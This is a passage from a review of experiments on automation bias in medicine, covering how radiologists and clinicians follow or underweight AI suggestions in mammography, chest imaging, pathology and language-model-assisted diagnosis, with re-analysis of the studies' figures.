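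It makes sense that the best readers' detection rate could fall the most on difficult cancers, since without CAD they caught 40% of these, compared with 29% for everyone else, and the program had correctly marked only four of the 15. But Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after looking at the results, and six readers are very few. People who rank highest partly through luck also tend to do worse the next time, with or without software, although the researchers thought this had little influence. In a separate analysis of the cancers that the program had failed to mark correctly, they found no significant effect on the best readers.

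### Planted errors and experience

In the best-known experiment on mammography and AI, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues made up the AI's suggestions. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), they asked 27 radiologists to give BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms, a training set, were all right. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, this gave the system credibility. The suggested category was wrong for 12 of the remaining 40 mammograms.

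| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that the very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, and that Dratsch was surprised the suggestions affected even them. Experience helped most with wrong suggestions that were too high, which could lead to needless tests. On the researchers' measure of how far these high suggestions swayed people, inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2.

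In the simple model of deference described earlier, the last column of the table is the share of decisions determined by the suggestions. Comparing accuracy instead of agreement makes the formula work for any number of categories. Under this model, the suggestions determined about 60% of decisions by inexperienced radiologists and 37% of decisions by the most experienced.

These shares depend on the assumption that the 12 mammograms were as easy to rate as the others. The study's main weakness is that no radiologist read them without AI, so nobody knows whether they were. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated half of the 12 correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points. If they would have rated only a quarter correctly, the suggestions lowered it by just five points, and most of the mammograms were too hard for them.

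The figures also don't show that inexperienced radiologists relied on the AI too much overall. Weighting their two accuracy rates by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions gives about 62% correct, less than the 70% they would have got by copying every suggestion. The very experienced group got about 71%, although they too followed many of the AI's errors.

### Real errors from a commercial tool

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison and used real errors from Lunit's commercial software. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again with the software six weeks later. The software outlined suspicious areas and gave each a score of up to 100, displaying every area that scored at least 10.

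The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the software had misread. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised a false alarm on 14 of the 20 normal cases. The table gives the median across the ten readers.

| Cases | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers that the AI missed | Sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 normal cases with a false alarm | Specificity | 21% | 39% |

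The drop in sensitivity is the strongest sign of errors of omission in any of these studies, because the same readers had caught many of the same cancers on their own. If, as in the deference model, readers took the AI's answer in a share *d* of cases and otherwise did as well as before, then 71% × (1 − *d*) = 39%, so *d* is about 45%. This is only an illustration, since it uses medians and attributes the whole drop to deference.

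The results for the false alarms don't fit the model. If readers had also taken the AI's answer in 45% of these cases, their specificity would have fallen from 21% to about 12%, but it rose to 39%.

Readers recalled 79% of these women before they saw any AI output and 61% in the second round. If they had seen through the false alarms and ignored them, they would have recalled about 79% again, so something in the second round made them less likely to recall women whose mammograms the AI had marked. Some commentary nevertheless treats the rise described above as evidence that readers saw through the false alarms. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes that their scepticism was reasonably well calibrated.

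The scores are one possible reason. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something for recall without AI, but only two did so with it. The study counts the software's marks as a false alarm, but a reader could easily take a score of 35 out of 100 to mean "probably not cancer". In a Swedish study of a Lunit product, researchers counted a mammogram as positive only if it scored at least 40. By that standard, the AI had correctly cleared this woman, and readers who dropped their suspicions were following its advice.

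The other likely reason is that readers became less willing to recall anyone. The fall from 79% to 61% is a shift of about half a standard deviation on the bell-curve scale of signal detection theory. If the same shift applied to the cancers that the AI missed, their recall rate would fall from 71% to about 51%. A general reluctance could explain roughly 20 of the 32 percentage points lost, leaving 12 for the AI's failure to mark those cancers. If the marks also prompted some readers to recall patients, the general shift was even larger. The 45% is better treated as an upper estimate of deference to the missing marks.

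Readers' sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would help distinguish between these explanations. A general reluctance should lower that sensitivity too, or at least limit how much the marks improve it.

### What the test conditions contribute

Every reader in Taib and colleagues' study worked without AI first, so anything else that changed over the six weeks looks like an effect of the AI. Readers who remembered a cancer from the first round would have done better in the second, so memory can't explain the drop in sensitivity and may have hidden some of it. But readers who had become used to the test might have called fewer women back for further tests the second time, regardless of what the software displayed. The old CAD trial avoided this problem by randomizing the order.

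Two thirds of the women in the test had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows how much this difference can matter. This study used the mammograms of 758 women from a Swedish screening programme, half of whom had cancer. The researchers knew what the original radiologists had decided, and had three radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, read the images again, first without AI and then with it.

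| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study readers without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study readers with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The study readers recalled far more women than the original radiologists had, probably because they noticed how common cancer was in the set. The researchers had tuned the AI to match an average radiologist in ordinary screening, and it brought the readers' recall rate part of the way back down. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues describe this as a kind of automation bias in which the AI shifts readers towards its own threshold for recall. They distinguish it from overreliance on wrong suggestions, which produces more mistakes of every kind.

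If this is right, tests with many cancers exaggerate the loss of sensitivity. Readers in such tests start with an unusually low threshold for recall, so AI has more room to raise it. Readers in an ordinary clinic already do not recall 98% of healthy women and have little reason to become stricter. The pattern in Taib and colleagues' study, where recalls fell for both missed cancers and false alarms, looks much like this rise in threshold.

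With AI, the Swedish readers still missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. They dropped about 25% of their positive readings when the mammogram had one suspicious sign, and at most 6% when it had three or more. This suggests that they weighed the AI's output against what they could see, and gave up a suspicion more readily when the evidence for it was weak.

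(Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also cite Dratsch's experiment as finding that radiologists followed wrong suggestions in 20 to 45% of cases. Those are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated *correctly* despite a wrong suggestion. They got the other 55 to 80% wrong.)

The AI also failed far more often in this test than it would in routine screening. Suppose six women in 1,000 have cancer and the AI misses one of the six. A reader would then see 14 such misses in about 14,000 mammograms, and trusting the AI when it cleared a mammogram would almost always be right. In Taib and colleagues' set, the AI missed 14 cancers and correctly cleared only six normal cases, so trusting it in this way was usually wrong. The readers had little experience with AI that might have warned them about such misses.

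It's less clear how the absence of clinical consequences affects the results. In a test, a reader's mistake doesn't lead to a needless biopsy or leave a tumour to grow for another two years. Readers may therefore pay less attention, or they may recall more women because false alarms do no harm. Comparing the same readers with and without AI removes some of this effect, but not if AI changes how seriously they take the test.

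### What eye movements add

Alberdi and colleagues proposed two ways the software's failure to mark a cancer could cause a reader to miss it. The reader might stop searching too soon and never notice the cancer. Or the reader might notice it, see that the software hadn't marked it, and decide it was harmless. The remedies would differ, because searching longer won't help a reader who has already seen the cancer and dismissed it.

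Taib and colleagues used eye-tracking cameras to look for changes in how readers searched. On the cancers the AI missed, the rate of fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one place) fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. On the false alarms, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. The researchers' abstract and Hall's 2026 article both report the shorter fixations for the false alarms, but AuntMinnie reports them for the missed cancers.

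The researchers interpret the lower fixation rate as reduced search effort that left cancers undetected. That may be part of the explanation, but over a 30-second reading, the change is only from about 14 fixations to 13. This alone seems unlikely to have cut sensitivity from 71% to 39%. An average rate also can't distinguish between Alberdi's two explanations, which depend on whether readers' eyes rested on the cancer before they cleared the mammogram.

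Hall's 2026 article also reports that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. Readers didn't know when it was wrong, so if an image without an alarm makes them search less, it should do so for healthy women too. However, the test included only six normal cases without an alarm, so it could easily have missed a small change in those cases.

In another eye-tracking study, radiologists searched less of the breast with AI but were no less accurate on average, so a narrower search isn't necessarily a fault. Jessie Gommers and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands recorded 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms. With AI, the radiologists fixated on 9.5% of the breast, down from 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds on suspicious areas, up from 4.4, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Hall (2025) reports that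 their sensitivity and specificity didn't change, while a broader measure of accuracy improved by 4%. A narrower search could still be harmful when the AI marks the wrong area, and an average over mostly correct suggestions wouldn't show this.

### Reading first, and seeing the AI's reasons

Radiologists might resist wrong suggestions better if they formed their own view first. Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, led a 2026 experiment that tested this. AuntMinnieEurope reported the results in *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps that highlighted the areas its suggestion was based on. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's suggestions up or down by one category. In some cases the radiologists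 saw the suggestion before deciding, and in others they gave an answer first and could then revise it.

| When the radiologists saw a wrong suggestion | Followed it, AI alone | Followed it, AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| After a first answer | 33.9% | 17.2% |

Giving a first answer before seeing the AI's suggestion made almost no difference. The comparison may even overstate the benefit, because the 33.9% counts only people who abandoned a *correct* first answer, and some first answers were presumably already wrong. If 86% were right, as in the readings without AI, then about 39% of the radiologists whose first answer was correct abandoned it. On the other hand, some of those who saw the suggestion first would have chosen the wrong category anyway. Either way, recording a first answer is much more useful for measuring the AI's influence than for preventing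 it.

Heatmaps seemed to halve the problem, but there are two reasons for caution. The heatmap round always came last, when radiologists were seeing the mammograms for the third time. The errors were also artificial. If the researchers changed the AI's category but not its heatmap, the two would sometimes have contradicted each other, and an alert radiologist could have noticed the error. When an AI really misclassifies a harmless spot, its heatmap is likely to highlight that spot and support the mistake.

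Experience again gave partial protection. The two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong suggestions they saw before deciding, compared with 30.0% for the two most experienced. Two people per group are too few to establish much, but the direction agrees with the findings of Dratsch and colleagues. It also doesn't contradict those of Povyakalo and colleagues. In their study, the most accurate readers missed more cancers because of the software than other readers did, since they would have found more of the difficult ones without it. The most accurate readers aren't always the most experienced.

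### AI as one of two readers

Many European screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. When they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides, which the NHS calls *arbitration*. Several programmes have tried replacing one of the two readers with AI, so researchers can compare how radiologists treat an AI's reading and a colleague's.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) used a randomized experiment to test whether radiologists defer to AI. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each woman, they saw marks from either the AI or a human first reader, shown in the same format. In a random half of the cases, they also learned the source. They could accept the marks, reject them or add their own.

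When the first reader was wrong, the odds that the second reader decided correctly were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI as if it was a colleague. Most of the difference came from second readers rejecting the AI's false alarms. Knowing who had made the marks also improved decisions. But second readers rejected 13 correct AI marks and so missed the cancers, whereas they never rejected a cancer that a colleague had marked. They seem to have been more sceptical of the AI in general rather than better at spotting its errors.

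The second readers corrected missed cancers less often than false alarms. Across both kinds of first reader, they repeated 32 of 52 misses (62%) and 201 of 394 false alarms (51%). Part of this difference must come from the images, since a cancer that one reader misses tends to be hard for everyone. But a false alarm also shows the second reader where to look, whereas the second reader has to find a missed cancer unaided. The images mattered for false alarms too. Radiologists rejected 63% of the AI's marks on large benign calcium deposits, which are usually easy to recognize, but only 21% of its marks on benign lumps.

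In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of 54,991 women in a working mammography programme, radiologists met to discuss every mammogram that the AI or either of two radiologists had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports what they decided when only one of the three had flagged a mammogram.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
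|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |

The radiologists were a third as likely to act on a flag from the AI as on one from a colleague. Multiplying the two columns shows that about 1% of the AI's flags led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.5% of the radiologists' flags. There may have been more cancers among the 95% of AI-flagged women who were not recalled, but only later follow-up could reveal them. The researchers suspect that radiologists trusted the AI too little, though they acknowledge that its flags may have pointed to signs that people find hard to see. A panel may overrule the AI because it can't see anything suspicious, rather than because it distrusts the AI.

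In a study of 50,000 women, 22 NHS readers arbitrated 8,732 cases and overruled many of the AI's mistaken recalls, according to an abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer. They also overruled its recalls of some women whose cancers were found later, between screenings or at the next round.

In both programmes the AI read the mammograms separately, and people then considered its alarms. This arrangement tests whether people follow false alarms, and they mostly don't. It provides little evidence about the danger in Taib and colleagues' experiment, where a reader sees that the AI has marked nothing suspicious and looks less carefully or doubts their own suspicion.

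Programmes that use AI have generally found more cancers. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings after AI was introduced, and that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. These are net figures, so a programme that detects one more cancer per 1,000 women may have found two more with the AI's help and missed one that a reader working alone would have caught.

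## Wrong suggestions in chest imaging and clinical diagnosis

Mammography experiments mostly involve specialists looking for one disease. With chest X-rays, researchers can also test doctors who aren't radiologists, because hospital and emergency doctors often read these images. In general diagnosis, doctors can compare the AI's advice with symptoms, laboratory results and medical history, which gives them more chances to notice an error but makes checking more work. The best-known experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used short written advice, scores or heatmaps. Newer ones often use language models, which can also produce arguments for their answers.

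### The same advice under two labels

Doctors might follow wrong AI advice because they trust machines too much, or because they tend to accept advice from anyone. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested these explanations in *Do as AI say*. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays, two of which, chosen at random for each participant, came with wrong advice.

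The label did not significantly affect accuracy, but wrong advice reduced it substantially. The published figures imply that radiologists diagnosed about 90% of cases correctly when the advice was right and 50% when it was wrong. For the other doctors, the rates were about 75% and 38%.

Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but this didn't affect how much they relied on it. Doctors' survey answers about AI may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it. Radiologists also rated wrong advice a full point lower than right advice on the study's scale, compared with 0.4 points lower among the other doctors. As with the experts in the *EduPanel* study, noticing a problem with the advice often didn't lead to a better decision.

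Because wrong advice was assigned to cases at random, the simple model of deference works better here than it did for most mammography studies. In that model, radiologists deferred to the advice in about 40% of their decisions and the other doctors in 38%. The other doctors made more mistakes because they were right in only about 60% of the cases they judged for themselves, compared with 84% for radiologists. Reviews such as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) report that non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. The non-specialists here did too, but because they were less skilled at reading X-rays, not because they deferred more.

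The experiment had no group that worked without advice, so the 40-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice.

Gaube and colleagues also sorted individuals by how they handled the two wrong suggestions. They called 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors "susceptible" because they got both cases wrong. But with only two cases, many people would get both wrong by chance. The table compares the results with those expected if everyone in a group had the same chance of resisting each wrong suggestion.

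| | Both cases wrong | One right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, observed | 28% | 44% | 28% |
| Radiologists, if all were equally susceptible | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Other doctors, observed | 42% | 41% | 17% |
| Other doctors, if all were equally susceptible | 39% | 47% | 14% |

The observed figures are close to what chance would produce. Some doctors may well be more susceptible than others, but this experiment provides little evidence of it. That may be why none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who was susceptible.

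A more recent mammography experiment by Sossavi and colleagues complicates the finding about labels, because radiologists were more sceptical of an AI's marks than of a colleague's. A real AI had made those marks, and its mistakes may have looked different from a person's. Gaube's participants saw human advice under both labels, so that experiment tested the effect of AI's reputation, not of the kinds of errors AI makes.

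### A wrong result that stays in the patient's file

A radiologist who wrongly overrules an AI may have to explain the decision in court. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether expecting a permanent record makes radiologists follow wrong AI results more often.

Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first round had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw "normal" or "abnormal" on each image as the AI's result, and the experimenter read it aloud. A researcher had made up these results, including four "normal" results for patients with cancer and eight "abnormal" results for healthy patients. The radiologists were told in one round that the AI's result would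 not be kept in the file, and in the other two that it would. In the last round, a box also marked the suspicious area on X-rays with an "abnormal" result. The researchers excluded one radiologist, who had partly guessed the study's purpose.

| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | Needless scans when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
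| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results clearly did harm, and correct ones made the radiologists more accurate for both cancers and healthy patients, so a general shift towards ordering more or fewer scans can't explain the table. The researchers had accurately told the radiologists that the AI scored above 0.85 on a standard accuracy scale where 1 is perfect, and the made-up results scored 0.87.

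The missed cancers are more worrying than the false alarms. Without the AI, the radiologists caught nearly all four cancers, so the images contained enough evidence to justify overriding it. The eight false alarms were on X-rays for which the radiologists already wanted a scan about half the time, and accepting a second opinion on such ambiguous images is much easier to defend.

The effect of record keeping is far less certain. Five radiologists each judged four cancers per round, which makes 20 decisions, so the gap between 33.0% and 26.7% is about one decision and wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). The gap for needless scans was significant (*p* = 0.03), but it was only about two decisions out of 40. The box seems to have prevented two or three missed cancers, but the round with the box always came last, when the radiologists had already seen the X-rays three times.

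If the effect is real, it may not be deference. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with a recorded AI result is legally safer. A radiologist might therefore order the scan despite being confident that the AI is wrong, just as a screener in Allegheny County might have followed a mistaken flag to avoid asking a supervisor for approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors that automation bias appears to depend on. This experiment suggests that accountability could make doctors more likely to follow wrong advice if they expect to be held accountable only for disagreeing with the AI.

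### Biased models and their heatmaps

Regulators have encouraged developers to make AI systems explain their output, partly so that doctors can spot faulty reasoning. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether such explanations help. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused patients' breathing failure. Participants saw two cases without AI predictions and six with them. In three of those six, the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced each prediction.

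According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which indicate age but are unrelated to pneumonia. A doctor who saw this could in principle have worked out that something was wrong.

| AI predictions | Change from 73.0% accuracy, no heatmap | Change with heatmap |
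|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the study rules out a full recovery but leaves open the possibility that heatmaps help to a useful degree. To use a heatmap, a doctor must understand what the colours mean and know which parts of the image should matter.

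Later studies of explanations have mostly been disappointing too, though they vary in what they tested:

- In an experiment described by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.
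- *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) found that explanations didn't significantly increase how closely doctors followed the AI's suggested prescriptions. Some participants complained that the factors in the explanation made no physiological sense. The paper also cites a test of a psychiatric prescribing tool in which explanations failed to protect users from deliberately poor recommendations.
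- In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), doctors answered, saw a language model's diagnosis and answered again, then saw its reasoning and answered a third time. Biased answers from the model held the doctors back, and showing the reasoning didn't help. The estimate of this effect is so imprecise that its confidence interval runs from 6 to more than 5,000, so the study supports the direction of the effect but says almost nothing about its size.

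The main exception is the small mammography experiment, in which participants seemed to follow wrong suggestions half as often when they saw heatmaps, perhaps because the heatmaps contradicted the altered answers. The biased models' heatmaps showed what the models had actually based their answers on, so they did not contradict those answers.

### Hiding the wrong predictions

If doctors can't filter out wrong predictions, software might do it for them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that withholds a prediction likely to be wrong and displays the message "the model defers to you". The 259 participants, from nine US states, decided how to treat patients with the same three conditions. Each saw three cases without AI and six with it, and three of those six included at least one prediction that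 the researchers had classed as potentially harmful. This time the model's errors arose without anyone training it to be biased.

Without AI, participants made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on the questions the model tended to get wrong. When they saw its predictions, this fell to 50%. Both figures come from the same set of questions, so question difficulty can't explain the drop. The 12-point drop is close to the 11.3-point drop in the 2023 experiment, which suggests that the earlier result didn't depend on the artificial biases.

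Withholding the wrong predictions restored only part of the lost accuracy, and it changed the kind of mistake people made. Participants who saw the message left more patients without the treatment they needed than participants who had no AI, especially if they had never used AI in their work. They had ticked a box confirming that the message gave no hint either way, but many may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Some mammogram readers seem to have done the same when software left an image unmarked.

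The experiment also gave the system an advantage that no real product has. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and hid some correct ones only to make the test more realistic. A system that had to estimate which of its predictions were wrong would still show some wrong ones.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

The largest experiment with radiologists suggests that they rely on AI too little, whereas the evidence so far seems to show that doctors rely on it too much. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. In random order, the radiologists worked with the X-ray alone or with the addition of AI probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. They reported how likely each abnormality was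 and whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers planted no errors in the AI probabilities, which came from CheXpert, a 2019 algorithm that uses only the X-ray. They judged all answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Showing them its probabilities moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history did help, reducing the average gap between their estimates and the panel's verdict by 4%.

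To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal *Bayesian*, who gives each piece of evidence its proper weight. They used cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without AI. Their model works with *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds that an abnormality is present:

log-odds after seeing the AI = 0.26 × (evidence from the AI) + 0.88 × (radiologist's own log-odds)

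An ideal Bayesian would have a weight of 1 in both places. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI then gives an output that is nine times as common in patients with the abnormality as in those without it. If the two sources of evidence are independent, the radiologist's estimate should rise to 69%. With the estimated weights, it rises to only 34%.

The researchers call this underweighting *automation neglect*. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same pattern in a separate experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations. This agrees with the pooled laboratory results in *Beyond AI advice*, where people rejected most of the correct advice they disagreed with.

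The radiologists' estimates got worse when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range. Neglect alone would make the AI less helpful but never harmful, because moving an estimate slightly in the right direction still improves it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to a second mistake, treating the AI's output as independent of the radiologist's own reading even though both come from the same X-ray.

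Suppose a radiologist sees a worrying shadow, and the AI estimates a 30% chance of an abnormality. Anyone who saw that shadow would expect a higher estimate from the AI, so 30% should be reassuring. But 30% is above the usual rate for the condition, so a radiologist who treats it as new evidence becomes more worried. In the data, radiologists on average raised their estimates when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, while an ideal Bayesian would have lowered them.

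These results are compatible with those of Bernstein and Jabbour, because a person can give an AI too little weight on average and still make mistakes by following its wrong advice. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 40%, and the AI gives a wrong but very strong signal, one that is 99 times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it. Even if the radiologist gives that signal a weight of only 0.26, the estimate rises to about 70%. Agarwal uses "automation bias" to mean giving the AI more weight than one's own evidence. This radiologist doesn't do that, but may still show automation bias in the sense used earlier.

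The way each experiment presented the AI's advice may also matter. Bernstein's radiologists saw a verdict, "normal" or "abnormal", while Agarwal's saw a probability, which is easier to discount. The benchmark is also imperfect because the five experts could share a mistake that the AI or a participant avoided, but the main results held when the researchers defined the right answer in other ways.

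Agarwal and colleagues conclude that as long as radiologists combine the evidence this badly, hospitals would do best to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. That would prevent people from following wrong suggestions, but it would leave nobody to catch errors in the cases the AI handles alone.

### Counting the right answers that AI overturns

Two recent experiments in pathology, where doctors examine tissue, seem to give very different estimates of how often wrong AI advice misleads doctors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that adopting the AI's mistake made the doctor's diagnosis worse in only 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. The AI also helped doctors correct 477 wrong diagnoses. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), doctors estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a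 sample. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment about whether that percentage was above 25%.

Much of this difference may come from how often each AI was wrong. An accurate AI leads to few harmful reversals even if doctors copy everything it suggests, so a low rate across all readings doesn't show that they were checking its work. The useful rate is the share of wrong suggestions that overturned a right answer. In the lung study, the AI was wrong in just 120 readings, and 12 of those (10%) were harmful reversals.

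In the tumour-cell study, wrong advice overturned 38 correct judgments, more than the 29 errors that correct advice fixed. Time pressure didn't change how often wrong advice had this effect, but it seems to have made the resulting estimates worse.

### Errors planted in a language model's advice

A language model can give a wrong diagnosis in a confident, well-written argument. *Augmentation or erosion?* says this plausibly makes automation bias more likely, but reports finding no study that tested the idea directly.

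*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors follow wrong AI advice when they can choose whether to consult it. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) along with their usual resources. Half were offered unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

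| | Unaltered advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% CI −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% CI −26.6 to −10.0) |

If these averages cover all six cases, they understate the effect of a single error, because half of the advice the second group received was correct. A loss of 14 points over six cases would mean a loss of about 28 points on each of the three cases with wrong advice.

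But the comparison group had correct advice rather than none, so a doctor who noticed every error and ignored ChatGPT in those three cases would still have been at a disadvantage. The trial therefore shows that doctors' answers depended on what ChatGPT suggested, but not how much worse they did with wrong advice than they would have done alone. It also didn't include doctors without AI training, so the course may have reduced the harm from wrong advice even though it didn't prevent it.

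Trials that compare language models with ordinary resources have found a different problem, which is that doctors can gain little from a model that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. But according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a later trial by Goh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about patient care, and a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion first or second. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either of these trials.

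### Citations that appear to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a language-model system that answers questions about skin disease and explains its answers by citing guidelines, textbooks and case reports, which doctors can check. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. For each question, they gave an answer, saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. CORA made the errors itself; the researchers did not plant them.

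The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. How they handled disagreement depended heavily on whether they thought the sources backed CORA up.

| | Switched from a wrong answer to CORA's right one | Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source seemed supportive | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| No source seemed supportive | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

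Sources that seemed supportive made doctors much more willing to accept CORA's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The signal detection measure *c*, which is lower when people accept more readily, was −0.56 with apparent support and 0.91 without it. Doctors were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when a source seemed supportive (*d′* of about 0.35, compared with 0.99), but the difference in *d′* is very uncertain because there were only 23 and 25 wrong answers in the two conditions.

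The citations may not have caused all of this. Doctors who already found CORA's answer convincing might have rated its sources generously, even though they were told to rate the two separately. A trial that attached misleading sources at random would show how much the citations contributed.

The doctors made more errors by rejecting good advice than by relying on bad advice, although the paper's title emphasizes false reliance. They failed to adopt CORA's right answer 61 times after getting a question wrong, and gave up a right answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. By the published counts, CORA was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so copying it every time would have beaten the doctors' 82.6%. Even where no source seemed supportive, CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements in which either it or the doctor had the right answer.

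## Altered risk scores and advice in experiments with officials and the public

Researchers who study risk scores often show different people the same case with randomly assigned scores. This lets them measure how the score affects people's predictions without knowing which predictions were right. They use this design because someone predicting whether a defendant will be rearrested can't check an outcome that hasn't happened yet, whereas a doctor who doubts an AI's suggestion can look at the X-ray again.

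### Scores raised or lowered by three points

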